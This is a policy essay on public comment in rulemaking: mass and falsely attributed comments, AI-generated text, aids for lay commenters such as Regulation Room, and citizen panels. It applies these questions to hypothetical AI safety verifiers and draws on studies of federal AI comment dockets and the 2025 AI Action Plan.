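When a dispute is about a fact, such as how toxic a chemical is, it makes sense for an agency to ignore how many people commented on each side. But many rules also depend on how much risk people should accept in return for some benefit. The law professor Nina Mendelson argues that agencies shouldn't dismiss large numbers of comments on questions like this. Where a statute leaves room for a value judgement, she thinks the agency should consider the values that commenters express and explain itself if it decides against them, though it needn't treat the comments as a binding vote.

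A commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform similarly argues that people who borrow a group's wording are still expressing their own views, and that companies also pay professionals to write their comments.

Epstein, Heidt and Farina reply that mass comments are in effect votes, so even hundreds of thousands of them have little value to an agency that must give reasons. The comments also come from people who chose to take part, mostly at the request of a few large organisations. An agency that wants to know what the public thinks could run an opinion poll, and Daniel Rauch has suggested adding polls to the comment process. Defenders of campaigns can answer that the lobbyists who usually comment are even less representative, and that few polls cover the details of a pending rule.

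Mendelson's argument is most convincing as a demand for an explanation. Suppose 50,000 parents write to a verifier to say that its threshold for a school chatbot, one dangerous answer in every 1,000 conversations about self-harm, is too high. The verifier can't conclude that most parents agree, or that these parents would accept a stricter chatbot that refuses to discuss health at all. But the letters show that many people object to the value judgement behind the threshold, and the verifier should have to say why it chose that number. If its reason depends on what most parents want, it could survey a few thousand parents chosen at random.

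### False names and inflated counts

Both sides of that argument assume that real people agreed to the letters. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic.

Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) summarises what the New York Attorney General later found. A campaign led by broadband companies produced over 8.5 million comments against the net neutrality rules. The companies' contractors submitted many of these under the names and addresses of real people who hadn't agreed to it. A computer science student used software to submit over 7 million comments supporting net neutrality under made-up names. Together, the campaign and the student produced about 70 per cent of the comments. If the FCC had decided by counting comments, the result would have depended heavily on which side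 automated more.

*Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, a recommendation adopted by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) in June 2021, separates the problems that this docket combined. The distinction is useful because thousands of real people may agree with an identical letter, and a computer may produce a good argument, but a false name deceives the agency and wrongs the person it belongs to, even if the comment is excellent. ACUS suggests that agencies use software to group duplicates, label comments that they know a computer wrote, and let people request the removal or anonymisation of comments falsely submitted in their names.

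People could also inflate the total without writing more comments. The form on regulations.gov used to ask how many people a comment represented, and it added whatever number the sender typed, up to 999,999. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one docket's count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on the grants proposal when the true number was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

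Officials can also struggle to tell whether suspicious comments are fake. In 2025 South Coast AQMD, which regulates air quality in part of Southern California, received a flood of emails opposing its own proposal. One thanked the agency's executive director for opposing a rule that the director's staff had written. According to Planning Magazine, the agency found suspicious patterns in the language and metadata, and contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three said they hadn't sent anything. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, who all said the same.

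Nine people are too few to show what share of the emails was false, especially since people whose names were misused had more reason to reply. The agency also didn't establish that AI had written the emails. But SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several other US communities have received large amounts of apparently fake feedback against renewable energy.

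### What cheap, fluent text does to a comment

AI makes duplicate comments harder to group. EPA's software looks for shared text, and Judge-Lord's method for ten-word phrases that appear in at least 100 comments, but a language model can give every supporter a differently worded letter that makes the same point. GAO (2026) reported in July that AI was making near-duplicates harder to identify in comments on tax regulations, and that officials risked being overwhelmed.

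A 2023 tax proposal on digital assets drew more than 44,000 comments, according to CFO Brew. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. If software could group all but 2,000 of them, reading the rest would take about a month.

Some agencies also use AI to read comments. The Department of Transportation uses it to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether a commenter supports a rule. Lee (2026) notes in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that agencies have to give reasons for their decisions, while people generally can't tell how these systems reach their conclusions. A tool that labels comments only as "for" or "against" could also miss a letter that points out a serious mistake, like the warning that EPA left unanswered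 in its ozone plan. A large number of varied letters could make such a warning hard to find too, intentionally or not.

When text takes little effort to produce, a comment is also weaker evidence of how much its sender cares. Suppose a million people use a product and 10,000 of them have had a serious problem with it. Writing an original letter takes an hour, so 5 per cent of those 10,000 write one, compared with 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The agency receives about 1,490 letters, about a third of them from people with serious problems.

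Now suppose an AI tool cuts the time needed to write a letter to a minute, and the shares who write rise to 20 per cent and 10 per cent. The agency gets about 101,000 letters. It has four times as many from badly affected people as before, but they make up only 2 per cent of the total and are much harder to find. Even if every letter is sincere and every name genuine, the agency learns less from the fact that someone wrote.

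An argument that others can check doesn't lose value in this way. If a commenter points out that a verifier's test leaves out long conversations, the point is just as good if AI wrote the letter. A personal account is more vulnerable, because a model can easily invent a convincing story about a nurse and a patient.

Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). This seems a poor idea because it would remove comments from people who used AI to express a real concern, and miss false comments that a person typed. Agencies would do better to check that the sender exists and agreed to the comment. H.R. 9643, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give every agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.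 Those policies could settle whether a real person may submit AI-written text.

### A campaign on a technical AI docket

Suppose a verifier proposes its test for school chatbots and a parents' organisation sends 60,000 letters objecting that the threshold is too lax. A week later, 80,000 differently worded letters arrive in support of the verifier, and nobody knows who organised them. The verifier would be foolish to count either set of letters. But if it ignores both, anyone could neutralise a real campaign by sending fake letters.

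Checking senders afterwards would be difficult. At South Coast AQMD's response rate of about 3 per cent, the verifier would have to contact some 3,500 people in each pile to get 100 replies, and those replies wouldn't be a random sample. It would be easier to make each person confirm their comment by email when they send it. Someone with thousands of email addresses could still cheat, and the check wouldn't establish that a sender was a parent, but it would stop people from using a stranger's name without access to the stranger's email.

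The verifier should then read the letters for distinct points and answer each one once, however many people made it. It could use the number of confirmed letters to help decide which of its value judgements to explain most fully, or to test with a survey.

The parents' organisation can also make its campaign harder to dismiss. It could submit one technical comment and have every letter support a specific request from it, such as a limit of one dangerous answer in 5,000 conversations. Industry campaigns already make specific requests more often than advocacy groups do. Parents whose children have received dangerous advice could attach the conversation, with personal details removed. The verifier could then rerun the prompts on the model without having to trust the sender. A reproduced answer would be hard to dispute, but a failure to reproduce it wouldn't prove the parent wrong, since models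 vary in their answers and developers update them.

The organisation should probably send the same letters to the school districts that buy the chatbot. A verifier paid by developers can ignore 60,000 angry parents more easily than a school board can.

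## Lay commenters, technical drafts and attempts to help them

A parents' organisation that wants a limit of one dangerous answer in 5,000 conversations first needs someone to read the verifier's draft and find the current limit. Federal proposals are already hard to read. Epstein and Blake write in *RegulationRoom* that rulemaking documents often run to hundreds of pages of dense, jargon-filled text. Reading the 200-page preamble to the fine-particle standard would take ten hours at three minutes a page, and the 100-word summary is no substitute for it.

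Reading the draft may not be enough either. EDGI's *research recommendations for writing informed public comments*, a guide from an environmental data group, advises that agencies act on information they don't already have. A commenter therefore has to know what the agency has already read, and that material is often scattered across technical documents. Someone objecting to a verifier's draft might have to look through the benchmark's documentation, the scoring instructions and the developer's safety framework to find out whether the objection is new.

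Reading-level formulas would miss most of this difficulty. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates a US school grade from the length of sentences and words. It rates the sentence "A model fails if its mean score is below the lower bound" at about fourth grade, the level of a nine- or ten-year-old. Most adults couldn't say what the sentence requires, because they wouldn't know what the score measures or what the bound is based on. Verifiers could therefore meet a legal grade-level requirement with text that lay readers can't understand.

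### Reading one evaluation closely

Tran and colleagues include a short, fairly typical evaluation of a language model in their study of comments on AI policy. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the places where commenters cited evidence, then checked how well it had done. The task is harmless, but a verifier could use many of the same methods. To dispute them, a reader would have to understand the following:

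1. The researchers compare the model's output with a "ground truth dataset". People labelled these documents by hand, so "truth" here means the researchers' own judgement. Four of them first labelled the same 153 passages and compared results. On where a citation began and ended, they scored 0.71 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then labelled another 101 documents individually.
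2. The standard measure for this task is "span overlap", which checks whether the model marked the same stretch of text as a person did. The model didn't report positions, so the researchers compared the wording instead.
3. They accept identical wording and also "near matches, defined as normalized Levenshtein similarity of at least 0.85". Levenshtein distance is the number of single characters you have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The similarity score adjusts for length, so two 100-character sentences can differ by 15 characters and still match.
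4. For sentences containing a citation, they report a precision of 0.819, a recall of 0.896 and an F1 score of 0.856. Precision means that about 82 per cent of what the model picked out was correct. Recall means that it found about 90 per cent of what was there. F1 combines the two into one number and gives them equal weight.

These choices are reasonable for finding citations, but any of them could cause errors in a safety test. Suppose a verifier uses the same 0.85 rule to check whether a medical chatbot correctly repeats the warning "Do not take more than four tablets in a day". If the chatbot leaves out "not", the sentence loses four of its 43 characters, including a space. The similarity is about 0.91, so the chatbot passes.

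The F1 score could hide a value judgement. Two programs might watch a school chatbot for conversations in which a child is in danger. Out of 100 such conversations, the first program catches 95 and raises 27 false alarms, while the second catches 78 and raises only 4. Both have an F1 score of about 0.86, but the first misses 5 of the conversations and the second misses 22. A parent, or a school counsellor who has to follow up every alarm, might have a view on which program is better.

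If the verifier's staff label by hand which answers are dangerous, a nurse could also ask who those staff are and how often they disagree with each other.

Once someone has explained the terms, these objections require no more than arithmetic. A nurse would notice the missing "not" immediately. Much of the difficulty is therefore in understanding the technical language, which is encouraging because other people can help with that. But readers who depend on someone else's explanation can object only to the parts that person chose to explain.

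### What officials say they want

In a 2024 survey by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne, former EPA regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations. A review for toxicologists, *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*, cites the survey and adds that regulators also thought testimony and shared experience could be effective. It passes on advice to put substance before volume and to help regulators find hard-to-get information.

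This is mildly good news for lay commenters, because the respondents listed experience among the things they found useful. However, what they found useful may differ from what changed their rules.

The toxicologists' review describes a case that resembles comment on a verifier standard, because the commenters were responding to a method rather than a rule. In 2023 EPA published a draft approach for estimating the combined risk from several phthalates, which are chemicals used to soften plastics. University scientists agreed with its basic way of adding up doses but said it should count more phthalates and do more to combine people's exposure at work, from products and from the environment. EPA's December 2024 draft analysis adopted some of their points. EPA may have been moving that way already, but the case suggests that outsiders without a commercial stake can sometimes influence a technical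 method while it is still a draft.

Those outsiders were scientists, and even scientists can find that regulators set their evidence aside because of how they reported it. One review of a single phthalate started with 1,184 potentially relevant papers and used 19. According to the toxicologists, reviewers frequently exclude studies that don't mention random assignment of samples or blind scoring, though researchers do both so routinely that they forget to mention them. A verifier that wants lay evidence should therefore say in advance what a usable report contains. For a bad chatbot answer, that might be the whole conversation, the date and the name of the product, all of which a parent can supply but might not think to include.

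A verifier should also be careful about screening comments by length. When Tran and colleagues assembled their collection, they set aside 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, 8,327 of them from individuals, because they thought short comments were unlikely to contain much substance. That filter makes sense for a study of citations, but an agency or verifier that used it would never read a nurse's two-sentence comment explaining that patients talk to a chatbot for an hour and that the test covers only one answer.

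### Regulation Room

The best-known attempt to help people write useful comments is Regulation Room, a website run by the Cornell eRulemaking Initiative, a group of researchers in law, communication, computing and conflict resolution. It began in 2009 and, by Epstein and Blake's account, hosted six live federal rulemakings with the Department of Transportation and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Farina and Newhart (2013), in *Rulemaking 2.0*, draw on the first five and describe three in detail:

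- In 2011 the Department of Transportation proposed replacing truck drivers' paper logs of driving and rest time with electronic recorders. More than eight million drivers would have had to use them or risk losing their licences. Over 95 per cent of the firms that would have had to buy the equipment were small businesses. Most large carriers already had systems that would probably comply, and the department expected them to favour a rule that imposed the cost on their smaller rivals.
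- In the same year the department proposed making airport check-in kiosks and most travel websites accessible to people with disabilities. It expected long comments from airlines and disability rights groups, but little useful detail from individual travellers.
- In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed new duties for companies that collect mortgage payments. It had heard mainly from consumer advocates and wanted to hear from borrowers, and from small lenders such as community banks.

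People usually explain the absence of lay commenters by Olson's theory, in which each person has too little at stake. That explanation seems incomplete for a truck driver who could lose a licence. Farina and Newhart emphasise three other barriers: people don't know the proposal exists, they don't know what makes a comment effective, and the documents overwhelm them. The first two would remain even if somebody paid for the comments.

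Putting documents online doesn't remove these barriers either. Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2012), in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, trace two decades of hope that it would. In 1993 a White House review recommended teleconferences and computer bulletin boards. The government's central comment website followed in the next decade, and in 2009 the Obama administration told agencies to use social media. The main new form of participation turned out to be the mass email campaign. The paper calls it "magical thinking" to believe that if we build it, they will come, and that if they come, policy will improve.

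Regulation Room used people as well as software. The researchers first worked out which groups were missing and where those people got their news, then advertised there. They told people how the rule would affect them, that they had a legal right to comment, and that the government had a legal duty to consider every comment. A recruiter for a private verifier could honestly tell people how they would be affected, but could promise a legal right to comment and a legal duty to consider comments only if a statute or licence created them.

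The team then cut the proposal into short topics and rewrote them in plain language, with the explanation on the left of the screen and the comments on the right. Readers could click through to definitions or the original document. Users had to attach each comment to a particular passage. This requirement sorted the comments by subject for the agency and made it harder to write only "I oppose this rule."

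Human moderators trained in group facilitation replied to newcomers. They corrected misunderstandings, pointed people to relevant parts of the agency's analysis and asked neutral questions to draw out detail. At the end the team wrote a summary, let the commenters check it, and filed it as a formal comment. When the final rule came out, participants got an email and could see where the agency had mentioned them.

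### What lay people know

The researchers mainly wanted "situated knowledge", their term for first-hand knowledge of the problem a rule addresses and of how the rule would work in practice. An owner-driver who knows nothing about cost-benefit analysis could still explain how a four-hour wait at a warehouse affects a rest schedule.

Lay commenters often convey what they know through stories. *Knowledge in the People* (Farina, Epstein and colleagues, 2012) opens with a remark by the conflict mediator J.P. Lederach, who listens to people's stories and wants to turn them into a list of issues. When he asks the same people about the issues, they tell him another story. *The value of words* (Epstein, Heidt and Farina, 2014) observes that policymakers similarly rely mainly on statistics and other technical data, and argues that they may be undervaluing commenters' stories.

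A story can't establish how common a problem is, but it can show that a problem exists or that an official has misunderstood how something works. That may be enough for a test designer. For example, a verifier might write 3,000 test conversations for a school chatbot in which the simulated student always says plainly that something is wrong. A school counsellor might comment that students hardly ever do this, and instead make a joke or say they are asking for a friend. A moderator could then ask what kinds of phrases the counsellor hears and how the conversation usually develops. The verifier could use the answers to write new test conversations and see whether the chatbot does worse on them. If it does, the results would show the problem without relying on the counsellor's word.

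This also complicates the proposal that the public should choose outcomes and experts should choose methods. The counsellor has no more right than anyone else to decide how much risk is acceptable, but knows something about the method that a machine-learning engineer probably doesn't.

Judge-Lord objects in *Public Pressure* that projects like Regulation Room judge citizens by the wrong standard. They try to make citizens' comments more like lawyers' technical comments, when most citizens' comments are part of an organised group's lobbying. That is a fair description of most comments, but the truck drivers and travellers whom Regulation Room wanted to reach had knowledge that was missing from the organised comments too. An advocacy group could also recruit such people itself and put the best accounts into its own filing.

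### Whether Regulation Room would work for a verifier standard

The results come from a favourable selection of rules, because the researchers and agencies picked proposals that directly affected identifiable people who were unlikely to comment effectively without help. Epstein and Blake advise against trying to help lay commenters when a rule needs specialised technical expertise or affects only a narrow group that already takes part.

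By that test, a verifier's biological-risk standard is a poor candidate. A pandemic would affect almost everybody, but few people know first-hand what a novice can do in a laboratory. Those who do, such as hospital biosafety officers, could probably read the draft unaided. A school chatbot standard is a much better candidate, because teachers, counsellors and students all know things that the verifier needs to know. Even there, it would make sense to choose carefully which parts they comment on. Counsellors could comment on what students say and which answers would do harm, while someone else reviews the formula for the confidence interval.

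If 2,000 people commented and half needed a ten-minute reply, moderators would spend about 170 hours on replies alone, or roughly a month of one person's work. That seems manageable for a large verifier, but less so for five competing verifiers that each have to recruit the same counsellors. The licensing official could instead run one site for all five drafts.

The verifier or official would also have to decide whether comments on the site count. Farina and Newhart warn against inviting people to discuss a rule on a friendly website and then telling them to submit their "real" comment elsewhere. Newcomers have no reason to do hard work unless it will matter to the decision. Farina, Newhart and Heidt go further and argue that a democratic government shouldn't encourage participation it does not value. A verifier that has already settled its thresholds would do less harm by saying so than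 by asking 2,000 people to spend an evening commenting on them.

At least some of the agencies mentioned Regulation Room's commenters in their final rules, which shows that someone read the summary. But Love's study of citations showed that a mention is weak evidence of influence.

### AI assistance

Language models can now do most of what Regulation Room's staff did for very little money. Among other reforms, Holm and Goodwin (2025), of the Center for Progressive Reform, propose technical assistance for commenters, and AI could provide some of it. Caputo's proposal is the most detailed and has three layers.

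Under the first approach, the agency would publish an AI-written explanation with its proposal and offer a chatbot to answer questions about it. The chatbot would cite the document or assumption behind each answer, and its answers would have no legal force. Under the second, an AI system would ask commenters how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer, then help them put this in terms the agency has to address. Under the third, the agency would use AI to group comments by the issues they raise and would answer each group. It would count form letters as a sign of public interest but not as separate evidence, and would disclose how it weighted different kinds of comment.

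Caputo thinks current models can handle the first layer, and cites a study in which a language model simplified hospital discharge summaries. A verifier's draft is probably no harder to put into plain language. But a verifier may have an interest in keeping the public from objecting to its draft, while a hospital usually has no such interest when it summarizes a patient's care.

Caputo acknowledges that an agency that controls the explanation could stress the benefits of its proposal, play down the drawbacks and describe the alternatives unfairly. It could do this without saying anything false. Suppose a parent asks a verifier's chatbot whether one dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations about self-harm is a strict limit. The chatbot could reply that the limit is stricter than most competitors' limits. Or it could reply that in a school system with 20,000 such conversations a year, the limit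 would allow about 20 dangerous answers. Both replies could be true, but they would lead to different comments.

The interview in the second layer could steer people as well. If the choices are that the limit is too strict, about right or too lax, the nurse who thinks the test should cover longer conversations has nowhere to say so. Caputo recognises that a structured system might force people's concerns into fixed categories, and suggests keeping a free-text option. That would help, though many people will use whichever option the software shows first.

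A riskier feature, which Caputo presents as a benefit, is that the system could help people see when they have no relevant objection. This would spare officials a lot of pointless reading. But suppose 1,000 people use the system, 200 have a valid point, and a fifth of those 200 don't comment because the system wrongly labels their point irrelevant. The verifier loses 40 valid comments, and the docket has no record of them. It would be safer for the system to flag a point that looks irrelevant but still file the comment if the person wants.

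Restricting a chatbot's answers to the record reduces invented facts, but it also prevents the chatbot from raising issues the drafter never thought about, and the most valuable lay comments may concern those issues. If the verifier never considered hour-long conversations, for example, its files contain nothing about them, and the chatbot can't list them among the rejected alternatives. A better tool would also ask commenters what they have seen in practice before showing them how the draft divides up the subject.

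Writing about decisions on individual benefits, Caputo expects people to accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they understand the reasons. If that holds for standards, even a good, neutral explanation could make the public more content with a lax threshold without making it any stricter. A verifier could then point to satisfied users as evidence that its comment process worked.

Commenters can avoid the verifier's tool by giving the draft to a chatbot they already use. This is free or nearly so, and they can ask it for the strongest objections to the draft, which the verifier's tool might omit. But the most popular chatbots come from companies whose models the verifier may be assessing. Commenters with a lot at stake should probably compare answers from two chatbots made by different companies.

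A licensing official could test these tools fairly easily before relying on them. For example, the official could plant several mistakes in an old draft standard, including an omission like the missing long conversations, and give it to a few hundred parents and nurses. Some would get only the draft, some would also get the verifier's tool, and some would also get an independent tool. The official could then count how many people in each group found each mistake, and check whether the verifier's tool led people to milder conclusions than the independent one did. Unlike a satisfaction survey, this would measure whether people understood the draft better.

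Caputo wants AI to set out the value judgements in a standard and leave the decisions to people. A system that presented its own answer as neutral could be doing what Caputo calls "values laundering". A verifier's tool could show a parent which models would pass at each possible limit, but it shouldn't recommend a limit.

### Citizen panels

Even when the choice is explained to commenters, they are still a self-selected group. A citizen panel instead recruits its members, often by lottery, and adjusts the selection so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and income. The members read a briefing, question experts who disagree with one another, discuss the issue among themselves and make recommendations.

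Farina, Newhart and Heidt think that rulemaking, unlike an election, should give more weight to views that are better informed and more carefully considered. A panel member who has spent two weekends on the question has a view of this kind.

California is trying a version of this with Engaged California, the state's public deliberation programme. In May 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to incorporate the findings of the programme's current exercise on AI into the work set out in the same order, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). This gives participants more than a comment period usually does, because agencies have been told to use what they said.

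How much more depends on what "incorporate" means, since an agency could change a policy or just mention the findings in a memo. The order also came about four months before SB 813 became law, so the Government Operations Agency would probably have to decide for itself whether to use the findings when it writes its criteria for verifiers, or to ask Engaged California a more specific question.

A useful question for a verifier standard would involve a trade-off. Suppose a developer can choose between two settings for its school chatbot. The first gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations about self-harm and refuses 5 per cent of harmless health questions. The second gives a dangerous answer in one of every 5,000 and refuses 20 per cent. In a school system with 20,000 conversations about self-harm and 100,000 harmless health questions a year, the second setting would prevent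 about 16 dangerous answers and cause 15,000 more refusals. Panel members could hear from a counsellor about where students go when a chatbot refuses to talk to them, then choose a setting. They wouldn't need to know how the verifier estimated the rates, as long as someone else had checked them.

A panel could also do this before any verifier applied for a licence. Ordinary commenters on the licensing rule have no threshold to dispute, but a panel can say how many refusals it would accept to prevent one dangerous answer. The official can compare every later application with that number, so one panel could serve five competing verifiers. The number would probably last longer than a benchmark, since people's views on such trade-offs change more slowly than AI models do.

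A panel would be much worse than an open comment period at finding mistakes in the test. Random selection brings in ordinary people, but it is unlikely to pick the counsellor who knows how students talk. If 2 per cent of the population has some relevant experience, a panel of 40 chosen at random has about a 45 per cent chance of including none of them. The organisers could invite such people as witnesses, but they would need to know that the experience was relevant, which an open comment period doesn't require.

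Organisers can steer a panel by choosing the witnesses and the options, just as a chatbot can steer a commenter. If the briefing offers only the two settings above, the panel can't easily recommend keeping the chatbot away from children under 16. It would help if a public interest group and a developer both reviewed the briefing in advance, and panel members could add their own options.

For biological tests, a small panel has an advantage over the public because its members could sign confidentiality agreements and see details that would be dangerous to publish. They would still need experts to judge the laboratory work, and outsiders would have to trust their account of what they saw. But they could at least ask why the verifier chose 10 percentage points over 5, and whether the reason was scientific or commercial.

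The panel's recommendations do not by themselves bind the verifier. The licensing official could require each applicant to explain where and why its thresholds differ from them, and could publish the non-sensitive part of the answer. An applicant that wanted to allow 20 dangerous answers a year, when the panel had recommended 4, would have to justify the difference before it got its licence.

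## Evidence from federal requests for comment on AI

Federal agencies have asked for public comment on AI many times, so there is some direct evidence of who comments and what they contribute. Many of these dockets are requests for information, in which the agency proposes no binding rule and has no legal duty to respond to comments. They are therefore better evidence of what commenters would contribute to a verifier standard than of how a verifier would treat their comments.

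### Who supplies evidence

Tran and colleagues studied who gives regulators evidence about AI. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "large language model", got 208 results, and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as a report or guidance, so the sample leaves out requests that agencies dropped.

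The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers removed short comments, duplicates and files with little usable text, which left 2,664. All of these seem to come from 26 of the 40 dockets, judging by the sample size in one regression.

The researchers used a language model to extract every citation, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They then sorted most of the cited sources by type using simple rules, such as counting a web address ending in .gov as a government resource. A second model looked up the 2,714 citations that the rules couldn't place. The researchers kept its 1,355 high-confidence answers and found three errors in the 623 they checked. Of the 26,540 citations they classified, 54 per cent were to websites and 20 per cent to research articles.

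Longer comments contain more citations, so the regressions hold length constant and allow for differences between organisations and between dockets. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table shows other commenters' citations relative to those of businesses, which are set at 1. An asterisk marks a difference from businesses that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources | Websites |
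|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* | 1.52* |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* | 1.63* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from individuals had the fewest. The universities' lead came mostly from citing research articles. Trade associations cited law over three times as often as businesses did, which the researchers take as a sign that businesses leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

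### Whether this counts against information capture

Tran and colleagues found that AI companies' comments contained few citations. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture, in which companies gain control of policy by overwhelming agencies with technical sources. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, under which the companies' comments would be full of citations. It also shows that universities and advocacy groups can write well-documented comments on AI, at least when they decide to take part.

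But Wagner's theory is about volume and complexity, and a regression that holds length constant removes volume from the comparison. The same model implies that a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company could match a university's citation count by writing twice as much. The researchers also excluded appended reports and other supplementary files, which was sensible because they wanted to study what commenters cited directly. However, a firm trying to overwhelm an agency might well put most of its material in those files.

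Suppose a developer sends an agency 80 pages about its own biological-risk test, with almost no citations because the results are unpublished, and a university sends eight pages with 30 citations. The university does far better on this measure, but the agency can look up the university's sources, whereas checking the developer's results would take much longer and might be impossible without the developer's help.

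The finding that businesses rely on websites is also hard to interpret. The category includes news stories, social media, and technical reports that AI companies publish on their own sites. A serious safety evaluation could therefore count as a website, while a weak preprint counts as research.

About half of business comments cited the company's own work, and other organisations cited their own about as often. Thirty-eight commenters made 55 per cent of all the self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Tran and colleagues suggest that the risk of information capture may lie with a few organisations that keep introducing their own evidence, whatever their sector. That seems plausible, though an organisation may cite itself because nobody else has studied the question.

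The researchers also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" that give an agency a wider range of options by drawing on many kinds of source. The data can't support this label, because the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured. An advocacy group could cite 50 sources of every kind that all support the same policy.

They also did not measure influence. Many of the dockets have not led to regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with the comments. A cited study may also have had no effect on the official who read it. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh at Georgetown University, used disclosure data to add up companies' spending on federal lobbying since 2020. By August 2025, Meta had spent $90.9 million, Amazon $84.5 million and OpenAI $2.6 million. Much of this had nothing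 to do with AI, but a company that can explain its position in a meeting has less need to document it in a comment.

### The short comments

The researchers excluded 10,452 short comments, 76 per cent of all they had gathered. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the excluded comments, and most of the rest were form letters.

Excluding short comments made businesses the largest group, with 709 comments, or 27 per cent of those that remained. Those 709 were only 5 per cent of the original collection, while short comments from individuals were 61 per cent. The regressions therefore omit most of the public's comments, and the individuals they include are unusual in having written at least two pages to a federal agency about AI. Even these individuals cited less than any other group, so including the rest would probably have widened the gap.

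A large share of the missing comments probably came from a single docket. Tran and colleagues don't list their dockets, but they downloaded some comments from NITRD, the federal office that published 10,068 responses about the AI Action Plan. If they included all of those responses, the Action Plan docket made up nearly three quarters of their original collection. They also reproduce two near-identical letters from people in animation complaining that AI companies want special exceptions to copyright law, the kind of complaint that dominated that docket.

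### Who wrote about the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days to keep the United States dominant in AI. On 6 February the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which actions should have priority. It gave people until 15 March and offered no draft for them to criticise. When it published the responses, the White House (2025) cited their "huge volume" as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI.

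According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 responses. About 95 per cent of these concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. IFP judged over 90 per cent of the individual responses to be extremely short, negative and without substance, so it took its 4,784 policy recommendations from 721 organisations.

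Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) were much more generous in *The People Have Spoken*. They had a language model discard anything unserious, off-topic or too vague, and it removed only 485 responses. The two analyses differ on thousands of comments because their standards were different. For example, an artist who writes two angry sentences about a company training its model on their drawings has made an objection the government could easily understand, even though they haven't proposed a policy.

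Besides copyright, the organisations disagreed about how to regulate AI. Large technology companies mostly wanted light regulation and a single national framework in place of state laws, while civil society groups put more weight on accountability and on who might be harmed. Some companies departed from this pattern, and two of the disagreements bear directly on verifiers. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory third-party audits. Anthropic wanted the government to require testing if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks.

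Individuals also outnumbered companies in a docket on a more technical question. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether developers should release their most capable models for anyone to download. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 comments, 74 per cent of them from individuals and 9 per cent from firms. They conclude that officials did little to reach a broad public and did not seem responsive to commenters. Australia, with a far smaller population, received 510 submissions to a similar consultation. It also held a virtual town hall and several roundtables, which may have drawn more submissions.

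### Whose requests reached the plan

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to group the words in the comments and the plan into topics, then compared the two. Individuals wrote mostly about the effect of AI on people's lives. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and AI development.

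Comparing topics doesn't show whether the plan agreed with the commenters, since a plan that rejected every request for looser export controls would still cover the same topic. Two other analyses compare particular requests. Dinesh looked at submissions from leading AI companies, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looked at 755 submissions from organisations of all kinds. The table combines their findings with the positions of Anthropic and IBM as Carvão and colleagues describe them.

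| Request | Who made it | The plan |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt some data-centre work from environmental review | OpenAI | Included |
| Create a nationwide water permit for data centres | Meta | Included as an option to explore |
| Support openly available models | Meta, IBM | Included |
| Override state AI laws | Amazon, Google, OpenAI | Partly: less federal money for states with burdensome rules |
| Improve the science of testing AI models | Amazon, Anthropic | Included |
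| Loosen export controls | Google, OpenAI, Meta | Rejected in favour of tighter enforcement |
| Tighten export controls | Anthropic | Tighter enforcement included |
| Protect creative work from use in AI training | Nearly all of the 9,000 or so individuals | Not mentioned |
| Pass a federal privacy law | Many organisations | Not mentioned |
| Set guardrails for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Almost entirely absent |

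Companies clearly did better than individuals. According to Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the major AI companies were getting nearly everything they had asked for except copyright exemptions for training their models. It is much harder to show that their comments were the reason.

Dinesh argues that the similarities can't be coincidence because the APA requires agencies to consider relevant comments. But that duty applies to proposed rules, and this was a request for information. The administration also wanted faster construction and less regulation before it asked for comments, so companies that requested either would appear persuasive even if their comments had no effect.

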